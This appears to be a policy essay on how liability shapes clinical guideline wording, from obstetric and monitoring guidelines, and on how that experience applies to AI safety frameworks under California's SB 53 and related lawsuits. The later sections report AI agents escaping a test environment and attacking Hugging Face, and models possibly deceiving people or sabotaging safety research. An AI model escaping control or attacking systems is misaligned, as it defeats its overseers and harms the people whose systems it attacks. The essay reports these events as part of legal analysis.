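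Cohen and Jaspan conclude that 30 minutes cannot be the standard of care if university hospitals miss it so often. That is a reasonable argument from custom. Their second argument, that babies delivered within 30 minutes did slightly worse than those delivered later, is weaker. Dangerously acidic blood was found in 4.8 percent of the faster deliveries and 1.6 percent of the slower ones, but teams hurry most when the baby is in the most trouble, so the comparison can't show that speed doesn't help.

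The same figures suggest that the rule might have protected obstetricians more often than they thought. Encephalopathy from lack of oxygen occurred in 0.7 percent of the babies delivered in time and 0.5 percent of the others. Across the 2,808 operations, that is about 13 babies delivered in time and 5 delivered late. So in roughly 70 percent of the cases most likely to lead to a lawsuit over brain damage, the staff had met the limit and could have cited it in their defense. By the firm-rule formula, a compliance share of 70 percent justifies a firm rule if B and C are equal, but not if C is three times B. The numbers are small, and meeting the limit would not answer a claim that the team should have decided to operate sooner.

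In 2007 Cohen and Jaspan asked the college to reaffirm, replace or withdraw the sentence. Physicians in 2015 and 2023 still attributed the 30-minute capability to the college. According to the 2023 study, critics take the number out of context in litigation. Outside the courts, Medical Xpress (2023) also shortens the sentence, describing 30 minutes simply as the recommended target for emergency cesareans.

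### Vague words for fetal monitoring

Plaintiffs' lawyers make the opposite complaint about the college's texts on electronic fetal monitors, which record the baby's heart rate during labor. They say the college kept its wording ambiguous on purpose. The college discouraged the term "fetal distress" in favor of "nonreassuring fetal status". The word "hyperstimulation", for contractions that come too often, became "tachysystole". In 2009 the college classified heart-rate tracings as normal, abnormal or "indeterminate".

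The college gave medical reasons for at least one of these changes. It thought that the term "fetal distress" could push obstetricians into unnecessary cesareans, and that the new term reflected how imprecise the readings are. The lawyers call this a pretext. Their best evidence comes from a member of the group that worded the three categories, who wrote that colleagues had significant concerns about the wording, "fearing its potential legal implication". So fear of lawsuits was part of the discussion, though the remark doesn't show which words it changed.

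The lawyers also object that the college accepts listening to the baby's heart at intervals as an alternative to the monitor in uncomplicated labors. They think this is meant to make the monitor's record look unimportant in court. The college cited a randomized trial in premature babies to support its view that monitoring does not prevent brain damage. The lawyers point out that staff in this trial took a median of 104 minutes to deliver a baby after the monitor showed an abnormal pattern, compared with 60 minutes when they listened at intervals. Monitoring may have failed to help because staff responded slowly. But the college had found no clear benefit from monitoring in the trials, so it also had a good medical reason to allow both methods.

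Some obstetricians thought that vague guidelines were also bad for physicians. In 2008 Steven Clark and colleagues described a safety program in hospitals with about 220,000 deliveries a year. As quoted in *Neurologic Birth Injury*, they agreed that ambiguous guidelines can help defend a case, but thought it better to prevent injuries with specific rules than to "defend various interpretations of the word 'immediately'". After the program began, malpractice claims fell by half and their cost fell fivefold.

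Those results have the same weakness as the early figures from anesthesia. The hospitals changed many things at once, including teamwork, peer review and the use of labor-inducing drugs, so nobody can tell how much the clearer wording contributed. Still, the program is evidence that an organization responsible for many deliveries can write specific rules without a rise in claims. A hospital system directly receives the gain from prevented injuries (G in the formula), while a professional society mostly sees its members' lawsuits.

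The college meanwhile wanted the law to protect members who followed its guidelines. Its list of reforms in *ACOG's push for medical liability reform* (MDedge) includes protection for physicians who follow evidence-based guidelines and for those who have legitimate reasons to depart from them. In *Do ACOG guidelines protect us from liability?* (Wharton and DiVenere, 2015), DiVenere reports that the college supported a bill in Congress to create safe harbors for physicians who follow their own specialty society's guidelines. Like Maine's law, the bill would have rewarded clear rules, but not necessarily strict ones.

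## Does fear of liability explain cautious wording?

Some radiologists and obstetricians were thinking about lawsuits when they revised particular texts, but it is harder to establish whether societies in general write cautiously for that reason. A society can soften a guideline's title, disclaimer or verbs. Lawsuits clearly influenced some disclaimers and probably some titles. Almost nobody has studied what shaped the verbs, which determine how much physicians are expected to do.

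### Standards, guidelines, options and parameters

Physicians have used many names for clinical practice guidelines. The National Library of Medicine, in *Current Bibliographies in Medicine*, listed practice standards, recommendations, policies, parameters and options, among others. In 1990 David Eddy, a physician who wrote a series of articles on how to design guidelines, distinguished three of these terms. As Hall reports, a standard in Eddy's scheme applies rigidly, a guideline is more flexible, and an option describes a choice without recommending anything. Eddy expected few standards and many options because physicians knew too little about the results of treatments and about what patients preferred, an explanation that does not depend on fear of liability.

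Other bodies with no physicians to defend also reserved "standard" for special cases. The commission that advised Congress on physicians' fees thought that societies could call recommendations standards when they were very confident in them, but that most should remain guidelines until research had confirmed them. In 1990 the Institute of Medicine defined guidelines as statements to "assist" practitioners and patients in making decisions. A society that dropped "standard" from its titles in those years may therefore simply have adopted the experts' vocabulary.

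The AMA said it used the word "parameters" to allow for differences in patients, resources and diseases. Its executive vice president, James Todd, also said that nobody could restrict physicians to one procedure for a condition, and that parameters must not rest on cost. Neither reason concerned lawsuits. Todd did complain in an interview that physicians do badly in court because anybody can claim that the standard is whatever he thinks it should be, but that is a reason to want clearer guidelines rather than looser ones. A reporter for the association's newspaper offered another explanation in 1989, writing that people were using loose terms to cover sharp disagreements.

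The medical profession was certainly thinking about lawsuits. In 1988 the same newspaper printed a commentary urging physicians to reject the term "standard of care". The AMA published a report on the legal implications of parameters in 1990, and Hall says it was mainly about whether they would increase physicians' legal exposure. He says the same of *Medical Standard Setting in the Current Malpractice Environment* (Kinney and Wilder, 1989). Edward Hirshfeld, of the AMA's general counsel's office, asked in a 1991 article whether parameters should be the standard of care in malpractice suits. But Mello quotes a passage from that article saying the association hoped parameters would reduce avoidable injuries and defensive medicine. This evidence shows that lawyers and scholars were studying the legal effects of guidelines, but not that they chose the word "parameters" or made the texts vaguer.

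### Why disclaimers are weak evidence of strong fear

Disclaimers are the clearest case of wording shaped by fear of liability. The psychiatrists' and radiologists' disclaimers refer to the standard of care, so whoever wrote them must have been thinking of courts. Relias Media's *Defend non-compliance with guidelines in chart* reports that each document from the obstetricians' national college includes a caution that it reflects scientific advances as of its date, may change, and does not dictate "an exclusive course of treatment". That caution could be aimed at a patient's lawyer, but it would also help a physician whose patient's insurer refused to pay for a different treatment.

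In the firm-rule formula, a disclaimer is meant to lower C, the loss when a plaintiff cites the guideline, without giving up B, the saving when a physician complied. It takes a few lines and doesn't require physicians to change anything they do, so even a society that worried only slightly about lawsuits would probably add one. A disclaimer is therefore good evidence that the society thought about courts, but it doesn't show that the society was worried enough to weaken the advice itself.

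Cautious wording also does not reliably stop experts from treating guidelines as the standard of care. A lawyer named Smith told Relias Media that he had seen many plaintiffs' experts testify that the college's documents were the same as the standard of care, despite the caution. He had also heard defense experts argue that they were only guidelines. A disclaimer may hurt a physician who followed the guideline and wants the jury to treat it as authoritative.

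Antitrust law gives medical societies another legal reason to stress that their guidelines are voluntary, because their members compete with each other and the law limits what competitors may impose on one another. CancerNetwork's *Agency lags behind private sector guideline development* quotes a speaker named Turner on federal guidance that in effect gave guidelines a safe harbor. He said a society may develop standards to help physicians make decisions, but may break the law if it uses them coercively or to put pressure on competitors. He advised making guidelines scientifically convincing enough that physicians would want to follow them. A society's lawyer could therefore insist on the word "voluntary" for reasons unrelated to malpractice.

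### Who says that lawsuits weaken the verbs

In 2004 the trade magazine *Medical Economics* suggested, in a passage that the blog KevinMD quotes, that guideline writers who see a plaintiff win by proving that a physician broke a guideline "may simply weaken the guideline". They would change what physicians "should do" to what they "might consider doing". The passage gives no example of a guideline that changed this way, and its accusers were plaintiffs' lawyers, who complained that the obstetricians' college wrote to shield physicians.

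Two guidelines discussed earlier fit this claim poorly. Obstetricians kept their sentence about starting a cesarean within 30 minutes despite a costly settlement and a published request to reconsider it. Radiologists tightened their rule on urgent findings in 2010, after years of lawsuits. These cases show that a society does not always weaken its wording when plaintiffs use it in lawsuits, though two examples cannot refute a general claim.

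According to the LSU Law Center's *The Importance of Setting Objective Standards*, malpractice defense lawyers resist explicit standards because a physician who has violated one is much harder to defend. The center agrees that this is true but says those lawyers overlook the suits that patients don't bring against physicians who complied. *Policies Must Be Consistent With Standard of Care, but Fluid Also* (2018) similarly recommends that hospitals consider litigation trends when writing policies, and that they leave some policies without a defined standard of care. This advice is direct evidence that legal risk can influence wording, but it concerns hospitals, and a plaintiff can use a hospital's own policies against it more easily than a national society's guideline.

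Guideline writers may also fear being sued themselves. *Clinical Policies and Their Role in Risk Management and Liability* (2015), by the medical-legal committee of the American College of Emergency Physicians, warns that people and organizations who write guidelines run some legal risk, especially if they hide conflicts of interest or let a guideline go out of date. The committee cites *Wickline v. State*, a California case, as holding that guideline developers can be liable. That stretches the case, which concerned a program that reviewed whether to keep paying for a patient's hospital stay. The Institute of Medicine thought that such review programs almost certainly faced a greater risk of liability than specialty societies did.

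The emergency physicians' committee provides useful evidence because its job was to look for legal risks. It worried that departing from a guideline could expose members to lawsuits, particularly in a specialty whose patients vary so much. Yet it did not propose weaker verbs and was more interested in safe harbors, which give guideline writers a reason to be clear.

Surveys of guideline writers would be better evidence. The nearest thing to one is *Practice guidelines*, a February 1991 General Accounting Office study of how medical specialty societies worked. It found that societies usually wrote guidelines to improve care or to defend themselves against forces outside their specialty, which could include insurers, rival specialties and lawyers. Their guidelines usually recommended a specific action for a given situation, so most were not vague even then. Maryanne McGuckin, who had helped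 develop a guideline on leg ulcers, told Relias Media in 1997 that fears of more lawsuits were unfounded, but she was only one of hundreds of guideline developers.

No published survey seems to have asked panel members whether legal risk led them to weaken a particular sentence. A plaintiff's lawyer could quote such an admission in court, so researchers would have to promise anonymity, and even then some members would deny having done it. Because such admissions are hard to get, the obstetrician's remark that colleagues feared the "legal implication" of new monitoring terms is valuable, but one remark about one meeting cannot show how common the fear is.

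### What the obstetric bulletins can show

Cautious wording suggests fear of liability only if the evidence would have supported firmer wording. *American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists practice bulletins* (Chauhan, Berghella and colleagues, 2006) provides a baseline. It reviews the 55 bulletins that the college had issued between June 1998 and December 2004 and had not withdrawn. The college graded each recommendation by the evidence behind it: level A for good and consistent scientific evidence, level B for limited or inconsistent evidence, and level C for mainly consensus and expert opinion.

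Of the 438 recommendations, 128 (29 percent) were level A, 143 (33 percent) level B and 167 (38 percent) level C. Fifteen of the 55 bulletins had no level A recommendations. If the college had used firm wording only for its best-supported advice, level A, about seven in ten recommendations would have been worded cautiously even without any risk of lawsuits. Thin evidence can therefore explain much of the caution, even if fear of liability played no part.

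But Chauhan and colleagues counted grades and did not examine wording, and a panel can write a firm rule on little evidence, as the anesthesiologists did in 1986. *Implementation*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's 1992 report on guidelines, points out that the anesthesia rules were precise and had almost unanimous support although they cited no scientific evidence of effectiveness. It adds that they were a direct response to liability, which seemed to be true of few other existing guidelines. So in the field where lawsuits most clearly prompted a guideline, the guideline was strict.

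Level A recommendations also made up a larger share of those on gynecology (37 percent) than of those on obstetrics (23 percent), where a claim over a newborn's brain damage can be very large. The odds of a level A grade were nearly twice as high in gynecology, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the two groups of bulletins cited similar mixes of randomized trials, weaker studies and expert opinion. Obstetric panels may have graded their evidence more cautiously because they expected it to be used in court.

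The bulletins suggest a more ordinary explanation than fear of liability. The trials they cite may have answered different questions from those the panel faced, or disagreed with each other. The number of references is a poor measure of how well they support a given recommendation. The bulletin on vaginal birth after a previous cesarean cited 105 works, of which only about one was a randomized trial, yet two of its seven recommendations were level A. The bulletin on antibiotics in labor cited about 21 trials among 59 works, and all four of its recommendations were level C. Across all 55 bulletins, the correlation between citing trials and giving level A recommendations was only 0.27.

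The 128 level A recommendations would be the best place to look for legal caution, because thin evidence could not explain cautious verbs there. A researcher could compare the verbs in the 54 obstetric recommendations with those in the 74 gynecologic ones. With so few recommendations, the comparison would probably detect only a large difference, about 25 percentage points in the share that use firm words. Chauhan and colleagues had no reason to make this comparison, since they wanted to show researchers where good studies were missing. They mentioned that the college publishes the bulletins partly to reduce professional liability, but clear advice that prevents injuries also reduces liability.

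### Other reasons for cautious words

Many physicians think no single rule can fit all patients, because patients differ. The emergency physicians' committee calls this the "snowflake theory" and reports that the AMA supported letting physicians modify guidelines to suit local circumstances. This explains why guidelines use soft verbs even where the evidence is good, since a trial measures an average effect that may not hold for a particular patient.

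Disagreement within a panel has a similar effect. Suppose a panel of twelve must agree unanimously, and each member independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting "should" and a 99 percent chance of accepting "may consider". The panel would accept "should" only 28 percent of the time and "may consider" 89 percent. Real members persuade each other, so the gap would be smaller. Disagreement may matter less in obstetrics, since the college credited a median of one physician per bulletin with helping to develop it, although its committees could also have argued over the text.

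A specialty society that accepted a wide range of care in its guidelines protected its members' income as well as their freedom. In 1990 federal inspectors investigating Medicare overuse were beginning to screen physicians against specialty societies' guidelines. Private insurers used the American College of Physicians' guidelines on common tests to decide which claims to pay. Havighurst expected insurers to have legal difficulty refusing payment for any care within the range a guideline accepted.

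Havighurst also predicted that government panels with consumer members would write more prescriptive guidelines than societies would. Even if they did, this would not show that fear of liability explains the difference, because societies might also write more loosely to protect their members' income or freedom to choose.

Fear of lawsuits and fear of insurers do, however, point in opposite directions for different kinds of advice:

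| Reason for caution | Advice to do more, such as an extra test | Advice to do less, such as skipping a test |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of lawsuits | Soft, because a physician who skips the test has broken a rule | Firm, because it protects a physician who skips it |
| Fear of insurers | Firm, because insurers will find it hard to refuse payment | Soft, because insurers could refuse to pay for the test |
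| Thin evidence | Soft only where the evidence is weak | Soft only where the evidence is weak |
| Respect for clinical judgment | Soft where patients differ | Soft where patients differ |

Anyone with a set of guidelines could sort the recommendations into advice to do more and advice to do less, then compare the verbs. A College of Physicians text commissioned by a health insurers' association called routine chest X-rays before surgery unnecessary unless the patient's history or symptoms "in the judgment of the physician" warranted one. This is soft advice to do less, which fits fear of insurers or respect for doctors' judgment better than fear of lawsuits, though a single example proves nothing. The comparison works better for tests than for operations, because patients sue over harmful surgery as well as over care they didn't get.

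### Comparing versions before and after a lawsuit

The most direct test would follow sentences through successive editions. Researchers would collect recommendations that plaintiffs had used successfully, and match each with a similar one that had never figured in a suit. Coders who did not know which was which, or which edition came first, would score how much each sentence demanded. The effect of the lawsuit would be

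effect = (after − before, sued sentences) − (after − before, matched sentences)

Suppose "must" scores 3, "should" 2 and "may consider" 1. If the average score fell from 2.0 to 1.4 for sentences quoted in lawsuits and from 2.0 to 1.8 for the matched sentences, the effect would be −0.6 − (−0.2), or −0.4. Subtracting the change in the matched sentences removes any general drift towards milder language. The two groups need to start out equally firm, because plaintiffs choose firm sentences to quote and a sentence that already says "must" cannot get firmer. Researchers would also have to exclude sentences for which new studies had appeared between editions.

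No published study appears to have made this comparison. If societies soften 30 percent of sentences in an ordinary revision and 45 percent after a lawsuit, about 160 sentences in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. At the obstetricians' median of eight recommendations per bulletin, that is some 20 bulletins in each group, or more if sentences in one bulletin tend to change together. Finding the lawsuits would be harder, because published opinions are too few and researchers would need insurers' files or lawyers' records. The obstetricians' college is the natural place to start because lawyers reported using its guidelines more than anyone else's.

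State laws that limit how patients can use guidelines in lawsuits don't help much in testing whether fear of liability explains cautious wording. A national society writes one text for the whole country, so it can hardly soften its verbs for physicians in only some states. Hospitals and state societies could vary their wording by state, so comparing their texts across states would be more informative.

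The Institute of Medicine's committee suggested a related experiment in 1992. Researchers would show people different versions of guidelines on a service of doubtful benefit and see whether judges or juries reached different decisions. One version would state that a physician could prudently leave the service out, another that a physician might want to provide it, and another would not mention it. The experiment would test whether softer wording protects physicians, but not whether guideline writers choose it for that purpose. If juries ignored the difference, a medical society would gain nothing in court by weakening its advice.

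Comparing editions would also miss societies that expected legal trouble and used cautious wording from the start. Drafts could help identify them. Since 2012 the emergency physicians' college has opened every clinical policy to public comment before its board sees the final text, and has used evidence from the comments to decide whether to change the draft. A researcher could look for comments that mention lawsuits and check whether "should" became "may" afterwards.

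## The legal weight of AI developers' safety frameworks

California law requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, whereas a physician who departs from a medical society's guideline may lose a lawsuit but breaks no law. A plaintiff could also cite a developer's framework as evidence of carelessness, and a state could treat it as a promise that misled the public. Several proposals would instead protect developers who meet a safety standard.

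### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

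The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside testing, and models that only its own staff use. The law sets almost no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could probably comply by writing that it would use outside testers "where appropriate", and the attorney general would then struggle to show that it had failed to follow its framework.

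The penalty is small for companies of this size. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can recover. That is about a millionth of OpenAI's valuation, which Florida's attorney general puts at over $850 billion. Before passing the bill, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false or misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

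The good-faith exemption covers only statements. A developer that honestly misread its own framework could still have failed to comply with it.

Developers may also rewrite their frameworks, and they have 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification. A developer could therefore loosen a rule, release a model the next day, and publish the looser rule weeks later, although it must summarize its risk assessments at release. A medical society can also revise its guidelines, but it can't time a revision to suit one member's case.

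In the firm-rule formula, SB 53 adds to C, the loss when the author has broken the rule, and adds nothing to B, the saving when the author has complied. If B is zero, a firm rule pays when

G > (1 − q)·C

A developer that expects to have followed a commitment in 19 of 20 disputes would need other gains worth more than a twentieth of the cost of a breach. If it expects to have followed the commitment in only half, those gains would need to exceed half that cost.

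### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

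OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not triggered. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker model already had the best results in the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

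Plaintiffs dropped the qualifications from the obstetricians' 30-minute sentence, whereas OpenAI itself supplied a qualification to its rule when it released the model. The qualification could be an honest explanation of what the drafters had always meant, or a change to the rule. If it was a material change, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and justify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

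The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Vague wording protects a developer better than it protects a physician. Experts can argue before a jury about what a vague guideline means, but a state that sues under SB 53 must show that the developer broke the framework as written. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law lets a developer choose its own plan.

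### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety protocols. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the state cannot yet enforce it.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, one tenth of California's threshold, has the capabilities that create such risk. Providers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. California mainly lists subjects for developers to write about, so the European code leaves them less room to soften their frameworks.

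Neither system settles who pays an injured person. The EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025.

### Frameworks in a negligence suit

People harmed by an AI system must usually sue under ordinary law to get compensation. Like a clinical guideline, a safety framework is mainly relevant to breach, but it could also help prove that the developer foresaw the danger. A developer that tests its models for autonomous cyberattacks cannot easily persuade a jury that it did not foresee one. Hedged wording does not remove this evidence, because a company that says it "may consider" safeguards against a risk has still identified the risk.

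In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts ask what was reasonable and not only what was common. They rely on the tugboat case, but it doesn't show that a voluntary text binds anyone. A court would more likely treat a safety framework as it treats a clinical guideline, as some evidence of proper care.

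The tugboat rule still matters more to AI developers than to physicians. Professions largely set their own standard of care, but in the cases Kierans and colleagues discuss, no court has extended that privilege to software companies. If every developer adopted the same weak framework, a jury could find the whole industry careless.

A plaintiff could also compare one developer with another. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. A framework that combined the best commitment any of the companies had made on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so they are poor evidence of how safely the companies work. But a lawyer could ask why a developer left out a precaution that a competitor had found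 practical.

Under the rules of evidence, plaintiffs can use a developer's framework against it, like the Cleveland Clinic's training papers, more easily than the developer can use the framework in its own defense. A developer that offered its own framework as proof of good care would be more like the physician who wanted the jury to read his own book. The developer could avoid this problem by calling employees to testify that they had followed the framework, or outside experts to testify that following it was reasonable.

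SB 53 could also help a plaintiff establish negligence. California's evidence code presumes that a defendant was negligent if the defendant broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. The defendant can rebut the presumption. Since SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks, a plaintiff might argue that breaking a framework triggers the presumption. Breaking a medical society's guideline would not. Developers could answer that lawmakers reserved enforcement for the attorney general and were concerned with catastrophes. The plaintiff's argument would be weak in a suit over one company's stolen data and much stronger after a catastrophe.

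SB 53 also contains two statements that lawyers may quote. One is that publishing a framework is an established "industry best practice", which would count against a developer that had none. The other is that safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, which would help a plaintiff argue that following a weak framework was not enough.

Under another theory, negligent undertaking, someone who takes on a task to protect other people can be liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness increased the danger or people relied on the work. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim alongside ordinary negligence, on behalf of a man who attempted suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. His case concerns a chatbot's effect on one user, which frameworks on catastrophic risk do not cover. But if a court applied the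 theory to a framework, making more promises could expose a developer to more liability, which would give it a reason to promise less.

### Promises to the public

States have mostly sued over what developers told the public. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a considerable number of people.

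Neither is a separate claim under SB 53, although the first could cover violations of other laws. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, but does not mention the Preparedness Framework. It is therefore uncertain whether this case will test a framework. SB 53 also fits the incident awkwardly, because it counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report, only if it causes death or bodily injury.

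The amount of money at stake depends on which law applies. California says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Under SB 53, the maximum for 80 breaches of a framework would be $80 million. The actual amount could differ under either law, because the court may count violations differently and many of the incidents may not have breached the framework.

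The other remedies could be worse for OpenAI. The state wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes in how it works. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that the exchange of documents before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Such documents may matter more than the published framework. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Softening its framework would not protect a developer from evidence of that kind.

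OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Under the tugboat rule, that would not be a complete defense. Bonta's office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court had ruled on any of this when California filed the suit.

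Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports ten claims, including four for deceptive or unfair practices and two for negligence. The complaint by the Florida Attorney General's office (2026) cites the Model Specifications, which set out policies for OpenAI's models, to show that the nonprofit parent controls the products and so must answer in a Florida court. To show deception, the state quotes advertisements and general assurances, such as OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission".

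General assurances are difficult to prove false, and courts often dismiss them as ordinary sales talk, whereas a commitment to run a particular test before each release is easy to check. Consumer law therefore gives developers a reason to keep general assurances and make specific commitments vaguer, unless courts start to punish developers for the assurances too.

Some promises AI developers make to governments are binding. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico article, says that OpenAI signed a binding agreement with Bonta's office in 2025, when it changed its corporate structure. The agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. OpenAI cannot rewrite this agreement on its own, although it can rewrite its safety framework that way. The agreement on responsible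 development that major AI companies later signed with the White House is not binding.

### Proposals to reward compliance

SB 53's rules on frameworks do not make compliance a defense in a negligence suit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary safe harbor for developers. Private bodies authorized and overseen by the government would certify that a developer met "a heightened standard of care". In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer for it.

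Ball wants the bodies to oversee whole companies, because developers update their models almost weekly and any threshold for a single model soon goes out of date. He also wants several bodies to compete, so that different approaches are tried. Developers could then choose the most lenient certifier, so he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Unlike a safe harbor based on a developer's own framework, his scheme separates the author of the standard from the company it protects.

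The protection would also be incomplete, because certification would raise B for harm that users cause but leave the developer's position unchanged for harm that its own systems cause. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, with no customer involved, so certification would not have shielded OpenAI from a suit over that attack.

California considered a similar bargain. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption in their favor in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, as the bill's sponsor.

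The governor signed the bill on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law directs a state agency to set requirements for independent organizations that assess the risks of AI systems. The law firm Wiley's summary, in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, mentions no protection from liability, so the presumption may not have survived.

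The agency has until January 1, 2028 to certify the organizations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article posted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The article also illustrates how expensive such work can be and how hard it can be to stay independent. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack, it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as those involved in the attack.

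Another proposal would let compliance with one rule count as compliance with another. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 adopted this idea only for incident reporting. The state may designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as its own, and developers may choose to follow that rule instead. A developer that makes this choice satisfies the state's reporting duty if it meets the federal rule and violates state law if it doesn't. In Maine, only physicians could introduce the subject of compliance in court, whereas under SB 53 the federal rule can count for or against a developer.

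Kierans and colleagues prefer nuclear power as a model. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues think a federal body could certify AI developers and offer a similar cap to encourage them to seek certification. They concede that a cap does not limit the damage an accident can do, so some victims would not be fully compensated if the damage exceeded the cap.

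### Guidelines and frameworks compared

The use of clinical guidelines in malpractice lawsuits can guide expectations about AI only where the two situations are alike. The last column gives each feature's likely effect on an AI developer, compared with a medical society.

| | Clinical practice guidelines | AI safety frameworks | Effect on softening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Mostly professional societies and hospitals | The developer | More likely: one company can change the text alone |
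| Who is judged | Individual physicians | The same developer | More likely: the author pays for a breach |
| How many writers | Many bodies, with over 1,600 guidelines by 1994 | Twelve companies by 2025 | Unclear: rivals' texts are easy to compare, but a few firms can weaken theirs together |
| Whether custom binds the court | Largely, in many states | No | Less likely: a weak text cannot lower the legal standard |
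| How often cases arise | Often: one insurer had 13.9 claims per 100 physicians in 1991 | Rarely so far | Less likely until a large case arises, then more likely |
| Whether insurers price compliance | In some specialties, with discounts of 20 percent or more | No known discount | More likely: a firm text earns nothing |
| How settled the evidence is | Mixed: 29 percent of one college's recommendations had good evidence | Poorly settled, with substitute tests for some dangers | More likely, even without fear of lawsuits |
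| Whether the law requires compliance | Usually not | Yes, for large developers in California | More likely: a specific promise is easier to break |

Most of these features make softening more likely, but they do not all matter equally. A developer both writes the text and is judged by it, which gives it reasons to soften the text and reasons not to. Like a hospital system and unlike a medical society, it bears the loss when a plaintiff cites its text and benefits when the text prevents an injury.

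A developer also has more control over compliance than a medical society does. The obstetricians' college could not make hospitals start every cesarean within 30 minutes, but a company can order its own employees to run a test before a release. It can keep q high by obeying the framework or by rewriting it, and the cheaper option depends on the commitment. Running one more test may take a few days. Pausing the training of a model while competitors continue could cost far more than any penalty under SB 53.

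Because so few companies write safety frameworks, the resulting standard could also be either stricter or looser. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, so one company's weaker safeguards could justify another's. In medicine, a hospital or an insurer could keep a stricter rule when a medical society loosened its own. Few outside organizations write comparable rules for AI, although those that California certifies under SB 813 might come to do so.

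Insurance is the feature that policy could change most directly. The Massachusetts anesthesia discount came before anyone had shown that the standards worked. Kierans and colleagues cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry suggesting that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. But insurers had decades of anesthesia claims to use in setting prices, and they have almost no claims from accidents with the most advanced AI models.

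## What the medical record predicts for AI safety frameworks

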